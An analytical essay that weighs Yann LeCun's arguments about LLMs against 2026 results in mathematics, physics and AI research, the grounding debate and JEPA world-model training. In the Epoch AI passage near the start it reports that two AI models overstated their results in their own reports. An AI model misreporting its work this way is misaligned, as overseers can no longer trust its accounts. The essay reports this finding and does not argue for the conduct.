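Physics is a slightly harder case for LeCun because he did not name it among the exceptions in Delhi. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors. A system that could only look things up could hardly have corrected those errors.

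These calculations are still symbol manipulation, even though they are about the physical world. Working out on paper how a particle scatters is quite different from predicting what will happen to a cup when someone bumps the table. LeCun's claim about the physical world concerns predictions like the one about the cup, which *TheoPhysEval* doesn't test.

### Research without a quick check

The results are much weaker when a model has to do its own research and no program can quickly check whether it is on the right track. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI. Human researchers had recently found a good one that neither model had seen, so Epoch could measure how much of that method's improvement each model achieved. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of it and Claude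 Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their reports.

Epoch also tested two newer models that had learned about the human method in training. They did better but did not fully solve the task. Retrieval could have supplied the main idea, so part of the difficulty must lie in getting an idea to work. This is only one task, though, and a model that fails to find one particular improvement might find another.

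Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the outcome fits LeCun's exception fairly well, because the agents could write the code but couldn't use it to produce research that the experts would accept.

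Both studies used models available by the summer, and the field moves quickly. Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, but did so in November with Alpöge's help. The difference may be due partly to a better model and partly to Alpöge, but nobody has run an experiment to separate the two.

### Symbols or checkable answers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement, but argued that people were reading too much into it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) gives three main reasons: the proof needed extensive guidance from a brilliant mathematician, it relied on Lean and Mathlib, and mathematics allows formal checking that is difficult to get elsewhere. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which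 beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and turned out to be of little use for anything else.

The first reason holds for this proof but not as a general limit, because OpenAI's model produced hundreds of results, mostly from single prompts. The second overstates the tools' contribution. Lean mainly checks steps that someone else has to find, and Mathlib, which people wrote over many years, has two million lines, about an eighth as many as the proof built on it. Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but Alpöge's note describes several, including the long chain of theta lifts.

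The third reason is the strongest. When a computer can check an answer, a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, and the checker can also do the scoring in reinforcement learning. Neither is possible to the same extent if an expert has to judge each attempt. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, make a similar point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

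LeCun instead thinks that LLMs are good at mathematics and code because these consist of symbols. 凤凰网's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports him arguing in Seoul on 12 October that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences, as in programming and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is far less predictable. Marcus thinks the important thing is whether a computer can check the answer. Both explanations fit mathematics, but they differ on other tasks. For example, a contract consists entirely of symbols, but no program can certify that it is a good deal. Stacking boxes with a simulated robot involves continuous movement, and a program can easily check the result.

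The two studies of AI research support Marcus on this point. Designing an experiment, writing the code and reporting the results are all done in text, so if symbols were what mattered, the models should have done well. LeCun could reply that choosing a good experiment requires predicting its result, which requires a model of the thing being studied. That may be true, but then the weakness also affects work done entirely with symbols, even if it is most visible in robots and cars.

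Many kinds of work could also turn out to be checkable. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and Yudkowsky includes improving AI itself. Epoch's result is a reason for some caution. An experiment will show whether a training method works, but each experiment takes time and money, while checking a step in Lean takes almost none of either. A model therefore has far fewer attempts to learn from when it works on training methods, and the time and money a check takes may matter as much as whether one exists.

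LeCun's position has moved a little since February. In Delhi he hesitantly excepted "some type of mathematics". On 12 October, six days after OpenAI posted its manuscripts, he told reporters in Seoul that current AI replays humanity's accumulated knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The exception now covers mathematics as a whole, and he no longer says we are merely getting an impression.

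LeCun has not changed his mind about what the results mean. After the Riemann proof, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote that superintelligence (AI that surpasses people intellectually) was arriving soon (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive would be an odd sort of superintelligence. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, presents this as a disagreement with Wang, while the Telugu news site Andhrajyothy (2026) describes it as a reply to Elon Musk. LeCun had made the same argument in Delhi, when he contrasted mathematics olympiads with the lack of household robots.

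The argument is consistent, but it has become harder to reconcile with the remark about retrieval. A system that proves previously unproved theorems and corrects experts' calculations is doing more than retrieving information, and this is no longer a minor exception. It is wrong to reject LLMs on the grounds that they only repeat what people have written. These results don't refute LeCun's narrower claim that success with symbols and checkable answers won't carry over to everything else people can do. The failures in open-ended research lend that claim some support, though they come from a handful of tasks and can't show that the limit is permanent. The results provide almost no evidence about how well LLMs understand the physical world, because none of the tasks required a model to see or move anything.

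## Understanding the physical world: text compared with sight

LeCun argues that a language model can't learn how the physical world works. He bases this mainly on a comparison of the amount of text used to train a large model with the amount of visual data a child has taken in by the age of four. According to Aktagon Signals, he made the comparison in the Delhi keynote. He went through the numbers at ETH Zürich in June.

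LeCun said at the summit that a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion words, or roughly 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes per token, that is about 10^14 bytes, which he equates with all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres in total, and LeCun assumes that each carries one byte a second. The child has therefore taken in about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the model has taken in through text. This comparison is his basis for saying that text alone will never be enough to reach human-level AI.

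### How the numbers have changed

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun gave a version of the calculation in which the child was about 50 times ahead. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, lists the assumptions behind that version, including ten bytes a second for each nerve fibre. Since then LeCun has raised his figure for the text and cut his figure for the fibres to a tenth:

| | March 2024 | June 2026 |
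|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 9 × 10^13 bytes |
| Rate per nerve fibre | 10 bytes a second | 1 byte a second |
| Seen by age four | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes |
| Child's data divided by the model's | 58 | 1.3 |
| Time for a person to read the text | 171,000 years | 457,000 years |

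The reading times assume 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, or 43.8 million words a year. LeCun rounds the second time down to 400,000 years, which is also the figure in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a report of a talk he gave in Paris. IT之家's figure of several thousand years can't be right, because finishing in even 5,000 years at eight hours a day would mean reading about 23,000 words a minute.

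In 2024 LeCun could argue that an LLM had received far less data than a child. By his newer numbers it has received about the same amount, so any advantage the child has must come from what the data contain. He draws the same conclusion from both comparisons, which suggests that his argument never depended much on the quantity of data.

### Bytes and information

LeCun's newer figure for the optic nerve, 2 million bytes a second, is the better one. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. That is 1.25 million bytes, or 2.5 million for both eyes, which is close to LeCun's figure. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the amount of distinct information is somewhat lower.

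People seem to use only a tiny part of the visual information they receive. In 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech reviewed measurements of how fast people type, play video games and memorise things, and arrived at about 10 bits a second. At that rate, a child would gather 72 megabytes by the age of four, less than a millionth of an LLM's training text. But those measurements were of how fast people turn information into choices and actions. A baby who watches a ball roll behind a sofa may learn something without choosing anything, so 10 bits a second is probably too low. The useful amount could lie anywhere between 72 megabytes and the full amount of visual information the child receives, which is more than a million times larger.

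Byte counts overstate the information in text too. In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used a large language model to compress a sample of Wikipedia to about 8% of its original size, not counting the model. Fridman suggested to LeCun that language might still hold much more information per byte than video, because people have already condensed their experience into words. LeCun replied that language is only a very approximate representation of what people perceive and imagine.

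Most bytes of video repeat what came before, which is an obvious objection to counting them. In Zürich, LeCun answered that this redundancy is "a feature, not a bug". In self-supervised learning, the method behind both LLMs and his own designs, a network learns by predicting one part of the data from another, which works only if the parts are related. Nine random digits give no clue to the tenth, so a network would learn nothing from random digits, however long it trained on them. In a video, a ball's position in one frame largely determines its position in the next.

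That is a good reason not to dismiss video, but it doesn't make the number of bytes a good measure of how much a network can learn. A camera pointed at a blank wall for four years would record plenty of bytes, but a network would learn almost nothing from them. LeCun added that you don't want too much redundancy. Text is also redundant, because LLMs couldn't learn from it otherwise.

LeCun is more persuasive when he describes what video contains. When someone carries a baby across a room, nearby furniture shifts more in the baby's view than the far wall does. The simplest explanation is that things are at different distances, so learning about depth helps a learner predict the view. People rarely write this down because their readers already know it.

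### People who can't see and models that can

A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If vision supplied most of what people know about the world, people born blind should be at a great disadvantage.

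In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort and compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind participants largely agreed with the sighted ones on everything except colour, even though sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than memorising descriptions. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can work out that it has fur.

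This counts against the optic nerve calculation, but less against LeCun's wider view, since he mentioned touch as well as vision in Zürich. Blind people handle objects, hear them fall and bump into furniture, experiences that an LLM trained only on text doesn't have.

Children also learn language from far fewer words than an LLM does. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay hosted by Wellesley College, multiplies 100 words a minute by 12 hours a day for four years and gets 105 million words, which it calls a ludicrously high estimate. LeCun's figure for an LLM is about 190,000 times as large. Something besides words must be helping the child, and it can't be only sight, since blind children learn to talk too. Some of the help may come from evolved brain structure.

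The calculation also leaves out the visual data used to train today's models. Google trained its first Gemini models in 2023 on images, audio and video together with text, and other leading models also work with images. The labs don't publish how many bytes of visual data they use, but plenty is available. LeCun notes that a child's 16,000 hours amount to about 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube, which Google owns.

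LeCun also objects to how these models learn from images and video. In 2024 he told Fridman that the vision extensions of LLMs were "basically hacks", because engineers turned images into something like text tokens and did not train the models on video. Some labs have since trained models on video. He still thinks that turning images into tokens loses most of what matters, and that predicting video pixel by pixel fails because so much of it is unpredictable. These objections are about how a network should learn from video, so they would apply however much video a lab had.

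Other researchers think that even good video won't be enough without a body. According to USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, a paper in *Neuron* makes this argument about models that process text, images and sound. LeCun doesn't go that far. He told Fridman that intelligence needs "some grounding in some reality", but that the reality could be simulated.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues tested language models in a simulated 3D arena where an agent has to find its way to rewards. The models could do some of the tasks, but children did better. The result is two years old, so the comparison may not hold for today's best models.

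### The object on the table

"Grounding" means a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never connects the word for "horse" to an actual horse. An LLM trained on text seems to be in the same position.

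LeCun often points to cats, which understand physical objects well without any language. Their example shows that an animal can learn about the world without words, but it doesn't show how much a machine can learn from words alone. Language models learn from text written by people who live in the physical world, and what those people write depends on how that world works.

In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*, LeCun made a testable prediction. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun thought that no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became.

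His prediction was wrong, and by 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner was citing it as an example of misplaced scepticism, since GPT-4 answered such questions easily. Models may have learned the answer to this particular question from discussions of the interview, but they can also answer new ones. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early, text-only version of GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and laying the laptop on top, an answer that probably no one had written down before.

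According to 虎嗅网's *世界模型：AI通往通用人工智能的新路径？* (2026), when someone asks what happens to a glass knocked off a table, today's chatbots explain potential energy, elastic deformation and stress waves, while a child of five or six just says that it broke. The article takes this as a sign that the models lack experience. But the longer answer is also correct, so text evidently did contain the information LeCun thought was missing, or at least enough for a model to work it out.

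Text may lack precision. Everyone knows that a glass moves with the table it's on, but if you jerk the table hard enough, the glass slides or tips over. A waiter can sense when this will happen, but few people write about it in enough detail for a robot to use. Verbal questions don't test this kind of knowledge.

### Looking for a world model inside the network

A language model could answer correctly by modeling the situation or by relying on learned patterns in words, so researchers have looked inside the networks. The best-known early experiment used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. About one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

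They then trained probes, small networks that predict a fact from a larger network's internal representation. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, against 26% when the larger network had not been trained. The researchers also altered the representation so that a disc appeared to have changed colour, and the network switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network had therefore built a model of the board from lists of moves and was using it to choose moves.

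Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, but probes also find spatial information in full-size language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) gave place names to Llama 2, Meta's text-trained model, and used a probe to extract approximate latitudes and longitudes from its internal representations. This also worked for places they had not used to train the probe.

A 2025 study by Junlin Han and colleagues, at Meta and Oxford, tested whether what a model learns from text carries over to sight. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, then connected them to an image encoder and gave them a fairly small amount of visual training. Models trained on more code, mathematics and other reasoning-heavy text reasoned better about images. Their ability to perceive what was in the images depended more on the encoder and the visual training. Text therefore seems to teach a model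 much of what it needs to reason about a scene, but less of what it needs to perceive one.

These internal models can also be badly wrong. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers gave valid directions nearly all the time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers forced detours at 1% of the turns, a transformer trained on the shortest routes succeeded only about two-thirds of the time.

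The 虎嗅网 article attributes this to the models having only verbal descriptions of journeys. But in the same study, models trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better, although their data consisted of the same kind of symbols. A list of shortest routes contains almost no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, so training on it does little to make a model learn the rest of the map. The variety of the data seems to have mattered more than whether it was verbal.

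In 2025 Vafa and a slightly different group repeated the test with physics. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits from millions of simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical formula that changed depending on which solar systems the researchers examined.

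This result is awkward for LeCun as well as for his opponents. The transformer was trained on the planets' positions rather than on text about them, which is closer to watching them. LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works by predicting what they will observe next, and this network did that extremely well without finding the underlying law. Training on observations instead of words therefore doesn't guarantee a good world model. LeCun would say that the network's design has to change too.

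### Einstein's elevator

In its November report, IT之家 linked LeCun's view to *LLMs can't jump*, a paper by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The paper is older than the coverage suggests, as it is dated 27 January, three weeks before the Delhi summit. Zahavy (2026) asks whether an LLM that knew what Einstein knew could have invented general relativity, and concludes that it could not.

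Zahavy divides reasoning into working out what follows from given assumptions (deduction), finding patterns in data (induction), and coming up with a new explanation for something puzzling (abduction). He thinks LLMs are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. He grants that a modern LLM could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but he thinks the hard part is getting to those assumptions.

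According to Zahavy, data could not have led Einstein to general relativity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory required. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from.

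Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Zahavy thinks Einstein could identify acceleration with gravity because he knew what both feel like. Since an LLM has never felt either, Zahavy proposes giving AI a simulated world in which it can act, for example by cutting the elevator's cable to see what happens. A video generator isn't enough, since it may show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in videos.

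According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that LLMs can perform one kind of abduction: choosing among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can come up with explanations for which no words exist yet.

One famous case is weak evidence for a general rule about discovery. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) objects that Max Planck's work doesn't fit the explanation. In 1900, Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in small packets while trying to derive a formula for the radiation from hot objects, and nobody has ever felt a packet of energy. The paper also describes a benchmark by Sun and Saparov in which LLMs had to explain observations about invented worlds. They did reasonably well in simple worlds and much worse in complicated ones, which suggests that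 their ability is weak rather than missing.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, argues that some discoveries consist of recognising that two fields are studying the same mathematical structure, and that a good diagram can be enough for this. In his example, a model looked at a figure from gravitational physics, suggested that its central structure was equivalent to one used to map mass in the universe, and then checked the equivalence. Farmer admits that a single episode can't show how often models manage this and can only count against the claim that they never do.

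He also distinguishes the claim that whoever makes a discovery must have a body from the claim that scientific knowledge originally came from people with bodies. If only the second is true, LLMs already benefit from those people's experience, because they train on what those people wrote and drew. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) mentions another reply to Zahavy, by Gangloff, who thinks that the "jump" is several abilities and that benchmarks should test each separately.

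If imagining a scene helps, a lab might be able to get the benefit without abandoning language models. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes letting an LLM generate a visual scene partway through its written reasoning, then use what happens in the scene to continue. People could inspect the scene along with the text and measure whether it improved the answer.

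## JEPA: predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun wants machines to learn from video with JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. A JEPA predicts only the representation of a missing part, which is the list of numbers a network turns that part into, rather than its every pixel. LeCun set out the design in a long paper in 2022. In his Zürich talk, he said he had been trying to train world models for about 15 years, "mostly failing for the first 10" because he was using generative models.

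### Why predicting pixels produces a blur

An LLM can give every possible next token a probability because there are only about 100,000 of them. After "She poured the coffee into the", it might put 60% on "cup" and 25% on "mug", so it can represent several possible futures at once. A small colour video frame of 256 × 256 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 196,608 in total, and each can take 256 levels. The number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits, so no network could output a probability for each.

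A model can still calculate the probability of a whole frame by predicting one brightness value at a time, much as an LLM predicts text one token at a time. Aäron van den Oord and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated images this way in 2016. But the method is slow, and most of the work goes into unpredictable details. LeCun gives the example of a camera that pans across part of a lecture hall and stops. A model can predict that the room has more seats and eventually a wall, but it can't know what the people in those seats look like.

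A simpler approach is to have the model output a single predicted frame and penalise the squared difference from the real one. Suppose a white ball on a black background is equally likely to roll left or right, and a particular pixel will be white (1) if it goes left and black (0) if it goes right. If the model predicts a brightness p for that pixel, its average penalty is ½(1 − p)² + ½p². Predicting pure white or pure black gives an average penalty of 0.5, while predicting mid-grey gives 0.25. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is therefore a grey smudge on both sides, which will never happen. LeCun ran into this problem in a 2016 paper with Michaël Mathieu and Camille Couprie. They trained networks to predict two frames of video from the previous four, and the predictions came out blurry.

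Diffusion models, which most of today's video generators use, avoid the blur. They turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, so different starting noise can lead to a ball on the left or on the right. LeCun accepts this, but says that producing one good-looking video is a much simpler problem than representing everything that could plausibly happen. He also points out that most video generators make their predictions in a compressed representation and only then turn them into pixels, which makes them more like his own design than the phrase "predicting pixels" suggests. Unlike a JEPA's representation, though, a generator's has to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture.

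### How a JEPA makes a prediction

Each training example has two parts: x, which the predictor can use, and y, which it has to predict. For instance, x could be one second of video and y the next second. Training then goes as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns x into a representation s(x).
2. An encoder turns y into a representation s(y).
3. A second network, the predictor, takes s(x) and outputs a guess at s(y). If someone acted in between, such as by turning a steering wheel, the predictor also takes the action a.
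4. The loss is the squared difference between the guess and s(y), added up over all the numbers in the list. An algorithm adjusts the networks to make it smaller.

If the video shows a car approaching a junction beside a tree in the wind, nobody can predict how each leaf will move. A model that predicts pixels has a higher loss for every leaf it gets wrong, whereas a JEPA can lower its loss by omitting the leaves from s(y) and keeping the car. LeCun compares this to the way engineers simulate the air around a wing. They track the velocity and density of small cubes of air and ignore the molecules, because simulating every molecule would be impractical and would soon become inaccurate.

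V-JEPA, the video version from LeCun's former group at Meta, uses a slightly different task. The researchers remove patches from a clip, tell the predictor where the missing patches were, and train it to predict their representations. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss as the absolute difference between the predicted and target representations, instead of the squared difference. *OmniRAS* (2026), which continues V-JEPA's training on video of robot-assisted surgery, explains that predicting representations suits this video because the model doesn't have to reproduce smoke or glints of light, so it can use its capacity to model how the instruments and organs move.

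JEPA doesn't fully solve the averaging problem. If it matters whether the ball goes left or right, s(y) has to record the direction, and a predictor that gives a single answer will again predict something in between. *VJEPA* (2026), a separate project despite the similar name, notes that V-JEPA makes a single prediction and proposes predicting a probability distribution over representations instead. So a JEPA handles unpredictable details well when they are unimportant, as leaves usually are to a driver, but has a harder time when they are important, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the road.

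### Collapse

An encoder that can ignore details such as leaves can also ignore everything else. If it outputs a list of zeros for every video, the predictor can output zeros too, and the loss will be zero, the lowest possible value. This is called collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly the same representation, from dimensional collapse, where the representations vary in only a few directions. An extreme case of dimensional collapse would be a list of 1,000 numbers that are all copies of the first. Models that have to reconstruct their data are less prone to collapse, because a list of zeros doesn't contain the information needed to rebuild a picture.

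One way to prevent collapse is to show the network pairs of inputs that don't belong together and push their representations apart. CLIP, which many language models use to process images, learns this way from pictures and captions. LeCun prefers two other approaches, distillation and information maximisation.

In distillation, x goes through one copy of the encoder and y through a second, called the target encoder. Gradient descent adjusts only the first copy to improve the prediction. The target encoder's weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's. After each step, they become m times their old values plus (1 − m) times the first copy's weights, with m just below 1. I-JEPA (for images), V-JEPA and Meta's image model DINO all use distillation.

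It works well in practice, but the theory is weak. Two encoders that always output zeros would have a loss of zero, and the method relies on training not reaching that solution. Balestriero and LeCun compare the search for safeguards against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole. The loss is also hard to interpret because the target changes during training. As *OmniRAS* points out, the loss can fall without the representations improving, so researchers have to test the encoder on real tasks to see whether training is helping.

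Information maximisation adds a penalty for uninformative representations. VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, takes a batch of images, makes two altered versions of each, and adds up three terms:

- **Invariance** is the average squared distance between the representations of the two versions. It plays the part of the prediction loss.
- **Variance** adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − σ) for each number in the representation, where σ is that number's standard deviation across the batch. If the encoder always gives the same output, σ is close to zero and the penalty is near its maximum.
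- **Covariance** adds up the squared covariances between different numbers in the representation. This discourages them from carrying the same information.

These terms can miss some kinds of redundancy. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and the second equals either the first or minus the first, with equal probability. On a graph, the points form an X. The first number determines the size of the second, but their covariance is zero and each can have plenty of variance, so VICReg doesn't penalize the redundancy.

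Balestriero and LeCun deal with this in LeJEPA, using a penalty called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation). SIGReg aims to make the representations in a batch look like a random sample from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread in every direction and no dependence between the numbers. This is hard to test directly in hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects every representation onto a random direction, which gives one number per example, and measures how far these numbers are from a bell curve. It does this for many directions (256 in the published code) and includes the average in the loss, so training changes the network to make the projections more Gaussian. It picks new random directions at every step.

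Projecting the X-shaped points onto either arm of the X reveals the problem. All the points on the other arm land exactly at zero, so half the sample forms a spike at the centre of what should be a smooth curve. A theorem by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold implies that if the projections are Gaussian in every direction, the whole distribution is Gaussian too.

SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley test to compare a projection with a bell curve. For projected values u and a frequency t, it computes the average of exp(itu), where i is the square root of −1. For a standard bell curve this average should be exp(−t²/2), and the test adds up the squared differences over a range of frequencies. In Zürich, LeCun described a different comparison, based on sorting the values. The paper rejects that approach because sorting is awkward to do across many processors. The method appears as VICReg in the machine-made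 transcript of the talk, but the random projections belong to SIGReg.

LeJEPA therefore needs only a prediction loss, SIGReg and one number to set the balance between them, with no slow-moving copy of the encoder. The largest LeJEPA image encoder in the main comparison on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of object, reached 79% accuracy. Researchers got this score by training only a simple classifier on top of the finished encoder. The training loss also tracked accuracy closely, so researchers can use it to choose between models.

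SIGReg's guarantee holds for infinitely many directions and a large enough sample, but real training has neither. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) adjusted batches of 256 64-dimensional representations to minimize SIGReg while confining them to fewer dimensions. The test accepted every batch that used only 48 of the 64 dimensions, and 90% of those that used 32. Adding directions didn't improve the test, but using larger batches did.

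Das and Chaudhari also argue that the Gaussian target is too strict. If two crops of an ambiguous photograph get representations that point in different directions, shortening both brings them closer together, so the prediction loss favours short representations for ambiguous images. But a true Gaussian requires length to be independent of direction. Their replacement, PolarReg, drops that requirement. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 percentage points higher. PolarReg improves one training recipe and keeps the idea of predicting representations.

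In June LeCun said that his team had not yet scaled this approach up and the best results for images and video still came from distillation. *LeVJEPA* (August 2026) is an attempt to train video models without the usual tricks.

### What the encoders can do

The first clear evidence for JEPA came from still images. In 2023, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues compared I-JEPA with the masked autoencoder, a generative design that fills in the missing pixels of an image. With a simple classifier on top, I-JEPA reached 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet after 300 passes through the training images, while a masked autoencoder of the same size reached 77.2% after 1,600. When the researchers instead retrained whole networks on labelled images, a masked autoencoder scored slightly higher. This suggests that it had learned much of the same information by predicting pixels, but in a form that was harder to use.

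*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) then introduced V-JEPA. It recognised actions better than earlier video models when the researchers kept the encoder fixed, and did better than large image models on tasks that depend on fine motion. Its successor, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025), learned from more than a million hours of internet video and scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a test with 174 kinds of action, such as pushing something to the left or to the right.

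V-JEPA 2 was good at recognising what was happening, but it had lost track of much of the detail about where things were. Mur-Labadia and colleagues traced this to the loss, which covered only the missing patches. Nothing encouraged the encoder to describe the visible patches accurately, so it seems to have used them to store information about the scene as a whole. Starting from a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, they made a series of changes:

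| Model | Recognising actions (accuracy) | Outlining objects (overlap score, out of 100) | Error in estimating depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, smaller version | 72.8% | 22.2 | 0.682 |
| Loss on visible patches too | 62.5% | 33.8 | 0.474 |
| Loss at several layers of the encoder | 72.1% | 38.6 | 0.463 |
| More images, a larger model and other changes (V-JEPA 2.1) | 77.7% | 47.9 | 0.307 |

The improvement is large, but it also shows that an encoder that learns what to leave out can obscure useful information. V-JEPA 2 had dropped unpredictable details like the leaves, but it had also made the outlines and distances of objects, which a robot would need, hard to recover.

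Researchers can also connect these encoders to a language model. With one attached, V-JEPA 2.1 answered 83.1% of the questions correctly on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. This complicates LeCun's advice to stop working on LLMs, because even if predicting representations turns out to be the best way to learn from video, a lab could keep its language model and use a JEPA to process the video.

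### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what babies know about physics by showing them something impossible and measuring how long they look. In an example LeCun often uses, someone pushes a toy car off a platform and it seems to float in the air. A six-month-old barely reacts, but a ten-month-old stares.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of V-JEPA. The researchers used pairs of nearly identical videos in which only one was physically possible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in one video, but never reappears in the other. As each video played, V-JEPA predicted the representations of the next frames, and the researchers used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. The model was right if its error was higher for the impossible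 video, so guessing would give 50%.

Without being trained for the task, V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of computer-generated videos, and 66% and 62% on two other sets, GRASP and InfLevel. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of video, less than a hundredth of the time a four-year-old has been awake, did better than chance on IntPhys. LeCun, a co-author, says V-JEPA is the first system he has seen acquire some common sense by learning entirely without labels.

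The 98% alone gives too favourable an impression, though. When Garrido and colleagues broke down the results for a slightly smaller V-JEPA, it did very well on support (98% on whether an object with nothing beneath it should fall) but no better than untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that one object can't pass through another. On InfLevel it also showed no significant gain for gravity. The model therefore lacks a good deal of what a baby knows. The researchers suspect that it receives too few frames per second to follow quick interactions.

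The study also tested VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder for video that predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. This supports LeCun, but the comparison with the language models is weak. They don't predict video, so the researchers couldn't measure their prediction error and instead asked them which of the two videos was impossible. Both language models also date from 2024. Garrido and colleagues say the results don't show that LLMs or pixel predictors can't learn intuitive physics.

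Four months later, some of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It uses more complex and varied scenes to test whether models can detect impossible events, in which objects vanish, change their properties, move discontinuously or pass through one another. Most models scored around 50%, the same as guessing, while people were almost perfect. The near-perfect score on the first IntPhys therefore reflected its simple scenes as well as what V-JEPA had learned. The *IntPhys 2* results date from June 2025, before V-JEPA 2.1 and all of today's leading language models.

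### What a JEPA recovers, and what confuses it

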